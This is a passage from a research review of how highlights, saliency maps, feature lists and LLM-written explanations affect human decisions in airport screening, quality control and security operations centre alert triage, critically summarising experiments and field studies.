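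Most experiments record only the final decision, so they don't separate a mark's effect on where screeners look from its effect on how they judge what they see. When the mark is wrong, a screener misdirected by it may never look at the real threat, while one who gives it too much weight looks at a harmless object and misjudges it.

### Looking less at the rest of the image

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes an older medical experiment that isolates the effect of highlighting on attention. Krupinski and colleagues briefly showed radiology residents chest X-rays with a circle around one region. The circled region contained a tumour only half the time, so the circle gave no information about whether it did. The residents still became better at telling tumours from harmless tissue inside the circle, and worse at finding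 tumours outside it.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tracked people's eye movements during a similar task. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool, mostly students, looked for a faulty bar in images of a chocolate mould with 81 bars. They had five seconds per image, and two-thirds of the moulds contained a fault. A simulated AI first labelled each mould as faulty or not. In half of each experiment, it also drew a red box around the supposed fault.

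The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer in the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see.

| AI output | Share of images | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Correct verdict, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed fault, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
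| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly found no fault, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Across all images, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, but a misplaced box nearly doubled the chance of missing the fault.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the real fault on 54% of images when the box was misplaced, compared with 75% when they saw the verdict alone. They also spent 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6 on the rest of the mould. The 21-point drop in how often they looked at the fault accounts for most of the 25-point rise in errors.

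Participants also seem to have used the box as evidence, concluding that the AI's verdict was wrong when they found the marked bar intact. This conclusion was correct when the AI had raised a false alarm, and it saved them a second per image. But when only the box was wrong, it led them to overrule a correct verdict, so the explanation caused under-reliance.

A correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and a misplaced one caused about 25. At these rates, boxes would reduce missed faults unless more than about 55% of them were misplaced. This average is less reassuring in security because a smuggler could pack an object that draws the box away from the weapon.

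### Working screeners and missed knives

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested misplaced marks with 112 certified screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 realistic colour X-ray images. Of these, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

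A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classified as a bomb. It correctly framed 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 false frames around harmless objects. One group of screeners saw all 32 false frames in harmless bags, a second saw all 32 in bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere, and a third saw 16 of each.

Screeners in the two groups with misplaced frames missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than the group that saw wrong frames only in harmless bags. For guns, which are easier to recognise, only the mixed group did significantly worse than that group. All three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs. They also took about the same time and gave the detector similar trust ratings, about 3 out of 7, so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

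The detector covered only explosives, so its frames gave no information about knives. The screeners also recognised and rejected most of the wrong frames. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching the bag once they had assessed the frame.

The 8-point gap probably understates the effect of a single misplaced frame. In the group where every wrong frame was misplaced, only 16 of the 32 knife images had one. If those images accounted for the whole gap, the frames lowered detection on them by about 16 points. The mixed group saw half as many misplaced frames but missed about as many knives. One possible reason is that a wrong frame in the other group always meant the bag contained a gun or knife, which could be a useful clue. The mixed group had no such clue, and neither do screeners at a real checkpoint, where nearly all wrong frames are on harmless bags.

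Two features of the experiment affect how far the result applies to real checkpoints. Screeners got credit for finding a knife only if they clicked on the knife itself. A screener who rejected a bag because of the misplaced frame got no credit, although at an airport a hand search might have found the knife. This could make the harm look greater than it is. On the other hand, 24% of the images contained a threat, compared with about 2% to 4% at checkpoints, even after trainers add test images. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more damage when threats are that rare.

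Misplaced marks may mislead students more than screeners. Huegli and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students searched greyscale X-ray images for knives and missed most of them when the mark was in the wrong place. The screeners' detection fell much less, which may be due to their training, but they also had colour images, in which threats are easier to see.

### Saliency maps at a simulated checkpoint

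Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, tested saliency maps instead of a detector's boxes. They analysed data from 280 members of the US public, recruited online, who searched X-ray images for guns, knives and tools such as wrenches.

Each participant judged 39 bags. The AI was right on the first 12, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. The three errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Wang and colleagues created them by changing the AI's output on easy images, so that participants could notice the mistakes without being told. For each bag, participants said whether they agreed with the AI. They could then open the bag to learn the right answer, which delayed them by ten seconds.

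Participants saw one of three displays:

- The control group saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.
- The saliency-map group saw a heat map over the bag whenever the AI flagged an object.
- The similar-images group saw two pictures of objects of the same kind from the training data. If the AI reported a knife, they saw two knives.

When the AI found nothing, both explanation groups saw only a sentence saying so. Some participants received an explanation for every bag, some only for difficult bags and some only on request.

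Participants noticed most of the AI's errors. Their agreement with it fell steeply on the three bags it got wrong and recovered afterwards. Among the 232 participants in the main comparison of explanations, those shown saliency maps were less likely to accept a wrong verdict than those shown similar images (odds ratio 0.30). At that ratio, if people shown similar images had accepted 30% of the errors, people shown saliency maps would have accepted about 11%. The saliency-map group's final decisions on those three bags were also more accurate, but the two groups were similarly accurate when the AI was right.

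The likely reason is that the similar images supported the AI's verdict, right or wrong. When the AI mistook a harmless object for a knife, participants saw images of two real knives, which may have made the mistake more believable. A saliency map, by contrast, marked a place in the bag that participants could check.

This does not show that saliency maps are better than no explanation. Only 121 participants were in the groups that allowed this comparison, where each person saw an explanation for every bag or for none. Those with saliency maps agreed with the AI about as often as those without explanations, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The type of display also did not matter significantly more when the AI was wrong. The clearest conclusion is that similar images from a single category can encourage over-reliance, but it is uncertain whether the saliency maps reduced it.

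The comparison between false alarms and misses has a different problem, which is that participants checked false alarms more. They accepted the two kinds of error about equally often, but the odds that they opened the bag were 3.4 times as high for a false alarm as for a miss. Those who could request explanations also did so far more often when the AI raised a false alarm. After the errors, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more than those who had seen false alarms, and they rated it as less harmful, even though missing a weapon is the more dangerous mistake.

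Wang and colleagues suggest that the heat maps made people more cautious. But participants saw heat maps only when the AI flagged something, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the heat map from that of the alert. Even without a heat map, a verdict of "knife" gives people an object to check, unlike a verdict of "nothing found."

The timing of explanations had no detectable effect on agreement or accuracy, but it did affect trust. People who received explanations on request rated the AI as more dependable than those who saw them for every bag. Some of them were also more careful, opening bags more often when the AI was wrong than people who always saw explanations did. An organisation that chose the design with higher trust ratings would therefore not necessarily get more accurate decisions.

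The task was easier than real screening. People in a pilot study identified 91% of cases correctly without any AI, two-thirds of the bags on which the AI was right contained a prohibited item, and Wang and colleagues meant the AI's errors to be obvious. They excluded one participant for agreeing with all three errors because they thought this showed a serious lack of understanding or attention. A real detector often fails on cluttered bags that are hard for people too, and checking the highlighted area may not show whether such a bag contains a prohibited item. Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with officers of the US Transportation Security Administration.

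### Feature lists and missed spam

A list of features presents some facts about an email or login and leaves out others, much as a highlight marks only parts of an image. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) tested such lists with 200 online workers. Each worker decided whether 80 emails, half of which were spam, were spam or legitimate.

The workers always saw the AI's verdict. For some emails, they also saw a graph or table of the three or seven most important features. The features were simple facts, such as whether the email contained a link or implied urgency, and SHAP calculated their importance. One group's AI was right on 50% of emails, and the other's on 88%.

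The feature lists made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Graphs were no better than tables, and people took longer with the seven-feature table than with the verdict alone. Accuracy depended mainly on how good the AI was. The group with the better AI made more correct decisions and was better at recognising false alarms, although it saw fewer of them.

The pattern was different when the AI called a spam email harmless. People were more likely to agree with it if they saw more features, especially in the 88% group. Extra information thus increased over-reliance on the AI when it made the error that matters most in threat detection. The evidence from the 88% group is thin, because each person saw only five missed spam emails, one with each display.

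The AI's errors were also artificial. Stites and colleagues trained a classifier that was right on 99 of 102 emails, then chose 80 of the emails it classified correctly. To create an error, they reversed the verdict but left the features and their importance unchanged. A worker who saw a spam email labelled "not spam" therefore saw the features that had led the classifier to identify it as spam.

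In a real miss, the list would normally include whatever made the email look harmless, such as a sender's name that matched the address. That list could be more persuasive than the ones in this experiment, which contradicted the verdict. People accepted more misses when the lists were longer, which suggests that they found the amount of detail reassuring and did not check whether it supported the verdict. If the display didn't make clear whether each feature counted for or against the verdict, they may instead have read the features as support. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and an organisation couldn't learn from either how people respond to faithful explanations of real errors.

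The emails were also easy to sort by checking whether the sender's name matched the address. The two matched in all 40 harmless emails but in only 8 of the 40 spam emails. Anyone who called every mismatch spam would have been right on 90% of the emails, slightly more often than the better AI. A feature list could have drawn attention to the mismatch, but apparently it did not help enough to raise overall accuracy.

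Chen and Talwalkar (2023) also conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that explanations did not help people detect fraud. However, attributions seemed to change behaviour in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment and Nguyen and colleagues' drone experiment. These results are all compatible if attributions mostly make people agree with the AI more, which raises accuracy only when the AI is right more often than the person.

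### Misses are harder to catch than false alarms

Boxes on images also leave people poorly prepared for targets the model misses. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to find a T among similar L shapes. A simulated model drew a box around the supposed T, and its accuracy in one experiment ranged from 50% to 95%.

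Even inaccurate models helped people on the images where the box was correct. But when the model was very accurate, people became less likely to notice its errors. They were also much better at rejecting a box around an L than at finding a T that the model had missed. They could reject a false alarm by checking one shape, but to catch a miss they had to search all ten without any sign that a search was needed.

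People did better on the detector's misses when told to concentrate on correctly classifying images without a T. Emphasising one type of image did little for false alarms, most of which they were already catching. The task used abstract shapes and people with no special training, but it isolates a difficulty that also affects the more realistic experiments. A highlight can explain an alert by marking an object, but the detector can't mark an object it has overlooked.

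It is less clear whether a missing highlight causes people to miss more faults than a plain "nothing found" does. In the chocolate experiment, participants missed 51% of the faults the AI had not reported when it could draw boxes and 43% when it gave only verdicts, but the difference was not significant. They looked at the fault equally often in both cases. They accepted correct "no fault" verdicts slightly faster when the AI could draw boxes, which suggests that the absence of a box reassured them somewhat, but not enough to stop them searching.

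### Shading by probability

Kneusel and Mozer trained a classifier to find restaurants of one fast-food chain in satellite photographs, then tested different ways of highlighting its results. One display tinted the photograph red, with a stronger tint where the classifier was more confident there was a restaurant. Another drew boxes around places the classifier scored at least 0.5 and left the rest unmarked. A typical image had six boxes, although it contained at most one restaurant.

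The table shows the results of two experiments with 90 online workers each. In the first, a buzzer sounded as soon as workers clicked on the wrong place, and they could try again. In the second, workers submitted one answer and then learned whether it was right.

| Measure | No marks | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with immediate feedback | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Restaurants found, with one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
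| Sensitivity (d'), with one answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

People with either kind of mark had a higher d' than both unaided people and the classifier alone, which had a d' of 1.97 to 2.19, depending on the threshold. People with marks also chose a location more often on images without a restaurant, which suggests that they used the marks as evidence. But their d' rose, so the marks also helped them tell restaurants from other buildings.

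Shading clearly outperformed boxes in the first experiment. In the second, shading also helped people find more restaurants, but when Kneusel and Mozer calculated d' for each person, the difference between shading and boxes just missed statistical significance.

The shading also did not have the usual effect of making unmarked targets harder to find. In the first experiment, when the classifier gave a restaurant a score below 0.5, people with shading found it more often than people with boxes or no marks. A restaurant with such a low score has no box, but it can still have a faint tint. People with boxes were no worse at finding these restaurants than people without marks, which may be because there were so many boxes. Someone who sees six boxes knows that at least five are wrong, so finding no restaurant in one of them is no reason to stop searching. In the chocolate and airport experiments,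 there was never more than one mark.

When there was no restaurant to find, shading increased the time people spent on an image from 9.4 to 11.3 seconds. Nearly all bags at a checkpoint are harmless, so taking 20% longer on them could delay screening too much to justify finding a few more threats.

This shading looks like a saliency map, but it shows how likely each place is to contain the target, not how much that place influenced the model's output. An X-ray system could produce graded shading by scoring each part of a bag separately. A SOC could not copy the method directly, because a login alert has no layout to search.

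### Whether experts resist wrong marks

The best evidence on how wrong marks affect experts comes from medicine, where radiologists have used computer-drawn marks for decades. According to Kneusel and Mozer's review, Zheng and colleagues gave board-certified radiologists marks of varying quality. Marks that covered 90% of the abnormalities, with one false mark for every two images, improved the radiologists' performance. Less accurate marks made performance worse than no marks at all, mainly because the radiologists missed more of the abnormalities that were unmarked.

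Kneusel and Mozer also cite a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues in which a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark. Expertise therefore does not prevent attention from going to the wrong place. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, marks that appeared with the image impaired radiologists' performance, but marks that appeared after they had interpreted it had little effect.

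Whether marks help may depend on the reader's skill. Müller and colleagues cite a later analysis by Alberdi and colleagues in which marks on mammograms helped less able readers but made more able ones worse. A large study of practising radiologists in 2016 found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy from such marks. The systems in all these studies were less accurate than current AI, so the results are better evidence of how experts respond to wrong marks than of how often current systems would produce them.

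Experts seem less willing than novices to accept an AI's judgement on difficult cases. In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues compared the two groups on images of cooling towers, which inspectors look for when they check that countries use nuclear energy peacefully. On the hardest images, the novices relied on the model more than the experts did.

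The airport screeners' results fit both findings. The screeners knew enough about explosives to reject most wrong frames, so they gave the frames limited weight as evidence. But rejecting a frame takes attention, and knowledge of explosives does not help a screener find a knife after they stop looking for one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of cases that researchers use. In the chocolate experiment, boxes halved the error rate over all images, because the AI marked real faults far more often than it misplaced a box. If the five types of AI output in the table count equally, the same data give an error rate of 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them. An experiment with many AI errors will therefore find explanations less useful than one with an accurate AI, even if people respond to each case in the same way.

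A display's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. Müller and colleagues compared boxes against a verdict alone, Huegli and colleagues compared wrong frames in different places, and Wang and colleagues got their clearest result by comparing two explanations. A display can be better than a misleading alternative but no better than no display. Huegli and colleagues did not test screeners without the detector, so their experiment shows the harm from misplaced frames but not whether the detector was useful overall.

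Highlights have larger effects, both good and bad, when the task is harder. When Müller and colleagues used a mixture of easy and hard faults, correct boxes reduced errors by 14 points and misplaced ones increased them by 10. With only hard faults, the figures were 31 and 25. People need more help with hard cases, but they are also less likely to notice the target by chance when the help is wrong. The same pattern appears in the airport study, where misplaced frames clearly affected the detection of knives but had less effect on guns. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people could do most of the task unaided, so a saliency map could do little to help or harm.

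A mark is less likely to mislead people when they can easily check it. Any visible flaw in a chocolate bar counted as a fault, so participants could dismiss a box on an intact bar at a glance, and false alarms did not lead them to report more faults. Müller and colleagues note that earlier studies with ambiguous images often found the opposite. An unclear shape on a scan may look more suspicious with a box around it.

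Many network features resemble the ambiguous scan, because a SOC analyst usually can't tell from a value alone whether it indicates an attack. Analysts may therefore rely on feature lists as evidence more than screeners rely on highlights, and may find wrong lists harder to reject. However, analysts can recover from a misleading list by searching other logs. None of the experiments in this section tested which difference matters more for working SOC analysts.

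## Written and conversational explanations

With a ranked list of features, the analyst must work out what each value means. A written reason offers an interpretation, such as "the password may be stolen", and a chat interface lets the analyst ask further questions. Language models can produce such reasons in several ways. The results may read similarly, but what the analyst can check them against depends on how they were produced.

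### Where the reason comes from

A language model can summarise evidence it has gathered. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an assistant they built for the SOC of a large university. Given a ticket number, it looks up the outside address in threat intelligence services and searches the SIEM for the internal address that communicated with it. It then finds out which device was using that internal address at the time and who owns the device. Finally, it writes a report with a verdict and a recommended action. An analyst can check each factual statement in the report against the logs.

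A language model can also restate attributions in prose. A separate detector raises the alert, and SHAP divides the detector's score among the input features. Software then puts the largest SHAP values, the feature values and some background into a prompt for the language model. For the jsmith login, the language model might write, "The unfamiliar address contributed most, followed by the failed attempts before the success." An analyst can check this against the SHAP list, but the list only describes how the detector calculated its score.

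When the language model itself decides whether an alert is a threat, it can be asked to justify its verdict, but the analyst then has no separate list to compare the reason with. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts the time available for triage at one to five minutes per alert. Longer chains of reasoning improve accuracy but often take too long to generate, so the paper proposes keeping only the steps that most affect the decision. The shorter version is quicker to read, though an analyst looking for a mistake may need one of the omitted steps.

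One report can combine these methods. For example, the university's assistant summarises evidence and then justifies a verdict, so its facts can be correct even if its account of how it reached the verdict is wrong.

### Testing whether the reason is faithful

Explanations that restate attributions are the easiest to test. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. Another then sends corrections to the model that wrote the text. Suppose SHAP gave the 50 MB transfer a value of −0.18 because backups of that size are common. A sentence saying that the large transfer made the login more suspicious would get the sign wrong, but most readers would find it convincing.

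*NEURON* (2026), a clinical study, found that written explanations covered 94% of the total SHAP weight. They scored 0.79 for how well they made sense of the case, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values alone. But coverage only measures whether the text mentions the important features, so it can be high even if the text is wrong about whether those features raised or lowered the prediction.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examined how five language models explained credit, education and employment decisions. Certain feature values led models to make plausible but false statements, and social groups in which those values were more common received less accurate explanations. The difference disappeared with a more faithful model. In a SOC, a similar problem might make explanations less accurate for particular kinds of alert, such as those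 that resemble a well-known attack.

SHAP values don't explain why a feature matters. If a written explanation gives a reason, the language model has added it from general knowledge. Even an accurate restatement repeats any fault in the SHAP output. If the top features change on a rerun, the written explanation will change too.

Faithfulness is harder to establish when a model justifies its own verdict. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites Huang and colleagues, who found that such reasons are often plausible but don't necessarily reflect the model's internal reasoning, and Turpin and colleagues, who showed that written step-by-step reasoning can be misleading. One possible check is to calculate SHAP values for the language model and compare them with the features it gives as reasons.

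An assistant's summary of the evidence can be wrong even when every search works. In one ticket that Banstola and colleagues examined, the alert linked to a web page about known malware as background. The assistant reported the malware as if it were on the computer, although nothing connected the two. In another ticket, it named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

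Omissions may be harder to catch, because there is no statement for the analyst to check. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a language model were more readable and consistent, and could reduce effort.

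### Good prose and good decisions

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations lead to better decisions. The explanations were based on the SHAP values of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. In one experiment, judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 42% of the time with the SHAP values and overall performance figures, and 39% of the time when they also had the written explanation. The difference was not significant.

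The explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. In one, they made the judges less likely to notice that the model was facing unusual data and its forecast was unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that text raised the judges' confidence whatever it said, but the effect was not consistent. In the error-estimation experiment, average confidence rose only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5 when the explanation was added, which was not significant. More importantly, the judges were language models standing in for people, so the results don't show how analysts behave, though they are a reason to run the same tests on analysts.

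*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia players rather than security analysts. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered questions, saw answers and written explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently were the best signs that an AI's answer was right. The players' choices were more closely linked to surface features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Only the use of specific evidence from the question predicted both the AI's correctness and the players' choices well.

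If analysts behave similarly, a reason that quotes several log entries may persuade them whether or not those entries support the verdict.

### A dashboard and a chat interface compared

Nguyen and colleagues' drone experiment compared written explanations with the explanations they were based on. Its 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not security analysts. The three equal groups all reviewed the same 20 intrusion alerts.

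One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another used a dashboard with four tools:

- SHAP values for the alert
- graphs of how each feature generally affected the probability of an attack
- counterfactuals, which showed what would have to be different for the AI to change its verdict
- a simulator in which participants could change feature values and see the new result

The third group typed questions into a chat window. A language model chose one of the same four tools, ran it and summarised the result in prose. The two groups with explanations therefore had access to comparable evidence.

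The AI was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. Nguyen and colleagues set its confidence scores independently of whether its verdicts were correct, so some wrong verdicts had high scores and some right ones had low scores. This kept participants from simply following the score. In real tools, confidence scores usually give some indication of whether a verdict is correct, so the results may not apply to a tool whose scores are reasonably accurate.

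In the table, RAIR is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and RSR is how often they kept their own answer when only they were right. The last two rows were calculated for this report from the paper's averages, assuming that participants either accepted or rejected each verdict.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
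| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Right verdicts accepted (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 6) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, and the group without explanations did worse. The dashboard group did four percentage points better, which is less than one extra alert judged correctly out of 20, and the chat group did one point better. With 19 people in each group, gains this small could easily be due to chance.

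The explanations led people to accept more of the AI's correct verdicts but did not help them catch its errors. Every group accepted at least four of the six wrong verdicts.

The dashboard looks more harmful when measured by RSR than by these counts. RSR fell by half, but people with the dashboard accepted about as many wrong verdicts as people without explanations. One possible reason is that RSR does not credit participants for errors they noticed only later, with the tool's help.

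Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made people less likely to check the evidence. The chat group had the lowest RSR, but they tested only for differences across all three groups, not between the dashboard and the chat. Individual results varied so much that the 18-point gap between those two could be due to chance. The evidence that explanations increased agreement is stronger than the evidence that chat was worse than a dashboard.

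### Four formats in a simulated SOC

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each of these formats:

- The confidence display used bars and colours to show how likely the AI's assessment was to be right.
- The written reason gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences.
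- The counterfactual might say that the alert would have a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying other values.
- The hybrid showed a confidence bar, and participants could open a written reason beneath it.

| Format | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Self-rated workload (of 100) | "Trust calibration" (of 100) | Changed their first judgement |
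|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual formats led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two, but did not differ significantly from each other. Participants were fastest with written reasons. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners said they hesitated to trust prose explanations.

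The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether any format was better than a verdict alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right. People may have done better with the hybrid because they caught more of the AI's errors, or because they followed a mostly correct AI more often.

The "trust calibration" score comes from a trust questionnaire, so a higher score shows more trust but not whether that trust was warranted. Rajhans describes the changes of mind with the hybrid as justified, but the measure of these changes includes those from right to wrong.

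The sample was small, and the gap between the hybrid and the written reason was about ten decisions out of 96. Participants spent around 20 seconds on each alert, too little time for a real investigation. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with a commercial interest in AI assistants, and calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts from all three tiers. During triage, the interviewees wanted to see the main signs of an attack, such as an email's origin, and to know what to do next. They rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature contributions. They also wanted to know how an alert related to their organisation, to earlier incidents and to other recent alerts.

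Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and had evidence behind them. This could be sensible, because an analyst can quickly check a well-supported output and reject it if it is wrong. But it could also lead analysts to prefer a tool that gives convincing reasons for its mistakes. Interviews can't show which would happen.

Rastogi and colleagues also present a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They produced it by coding interview statements for trust and level of detail, then averaging the trust scores at each level. For example, an analyst who said a quick summary would make them trust the system was coded as having high trust at moderate detail. The curve therefore describes what analysts said about trust, and the researchers did not observe which alerts they accepted.

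Rastogi and colleagues report that, in a simulation with ten alerts, explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with the adapted explanations and 64% of the time with basic ones. The researchers don't say how many people took part. Matching the model's confidence is also useful only if that confidence is accurate.

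Practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) had similar complaints about SOC reports. One said that reports often listed addresses without the systems' locations or purposes, so the team had to investigate again. Another wanted to know what had changed compared with the past. Restating SHAP values would not provide these details unless the detector used them.

Explanations also take work to read. For *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 people, including threat intelligence analysts, detection engineers and security executives. They call the effort of reading and verifying confidence scores, attributions and evidence trails "explanation load". AI had reduced the work of sorting through raw events but added this work.

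Singh and Mulgund also found that people went through periods of deferring to the AI and of doubting it. Whether people overrode the AI depended partly on whether they could defend that decision later. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes the same research but reports 32 interviews. AI wrote that article and university staff edited it, so the researchers' abstract is the better source for the interviews it covers.

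### Right decisions without the right reasons

An analyst has to be able to explain a decision to defend it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC could do this. The analysts had 30 minutes to review six cases from their own SOC, using their normal tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

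They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). They gave a reason for 57 of those 60, but only 22 of the reasons (39%) were correct. So 22 of the 72 decisions (31%) were right and backed by a correct reason. The table shows the results for each case.

| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct reasons (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for security flaws | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic | 11 | 1 |
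| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The counts of correct reasons for each case add up to 23, one more than the paper's total. The paper also mostly treats the Windows case as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote. Neither inconsistency changes the overall pattern.

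The developers' traffic was harmless because of a firewall rule specific to that company. Nearly everyone recognised it as a false alarm, but only one person gave the correct reason. Some said it simply felt normal. People with more experience or self-confidence did not reliably give better explanations.

Some analysts may have understood more than they wrote. They had about five minutes per case and may have had little practice at explaining decisions in writing. Moosmann and colleagues also rejected reasons in which analysts only repeated the alert's name or wrote that the activity looked suspicious.

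Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's database of devices. An assistant that gathers those facts could be useful even if its verdicts are unreliable. However, an analyst who recognises a false alarm by intuition may accept a persuasive but wrong explanation of why it is false, and colleagues will then read that explanation in the ticket.

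### Language models in working SOCs

Records from SOCs suggest that analysts have used language models mostly to understand and write things. Ndichu and colleagues describe a study of 3,090 GPT-4 queries from 45 analysts at one organisation over ten months. The analysts used 31% of the queries for understanding and writing commands, and 22% for writing and editing text. Most of the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) also valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

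The effects on performance are less clear. In a trial by Microsoft, 149 novices were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate with its security assistant, but Microsoft was testing its own product and the trial did not include experienced analysts.

Banstola and colleagues analysed 108 live tickets on which six experienced analysts in a university SOC chose to use an assistant between April and July 2026. Three of the analysts handled 100 of those tickets. Two of the researchers had previously worked there for 14 months and built the assistant around the SOC's existing routine.

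The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text on 91% of the tickets, but their final verdict matched the assistant's on only 67%, and they kept its recommended action on 69%. Analysts who rejected the recommendation reused nearly as much of the text as those who kept it. Counting how often AI-written text ends up in tickets would therefore overstate how often analysts follow the AI's judgement.

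Many disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those came from a single rule that detected a tool students often use to make their computers reachable from the internet. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up.

In seven cases, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear AI error and the other six matters of judgement. No independent analyst re-examined the tickets, so the study can't show how often the assistant or the analyst was right.

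On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. They may have had good reason to be sure, but a colleague who reads the ticket later won't know that the assistant expressed uncertainty.

The analysts rarely used the assistant for conversation. They sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and one message asked for an explanation. They usually started an investigation, waited for the report and then decided whether to use it. The three main users estimated that the assistant saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody had timed their work without it.

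Analysts used the assistant much more once it showed its sources. In the first four weeks, they used it on only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, because the language model could not invent these as it could a sentence about a search result. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets. They were also becoming more familiar with it, and the researchers made other changes, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase.

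A screenshot can confirm a fact without supporting the assistant's conclusion. When the assistant wrongly reported malware on a computer, it had looked up a real record of that malware. A screenshot would have shown the record accurately, but the analyst would still have had to notice that nothing connected the record to that computer.

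## Why analysts ignore correct alarms

An analyst can check an assistant's report only after opening the alert, and people sometimes ignore correct alarms. In 2013, attackers installed malware in the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a detection tool the company had bought months earlier raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but security staff had switched that function off.

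### Cry-wolf effect, alert fatigue and algorithm aversion

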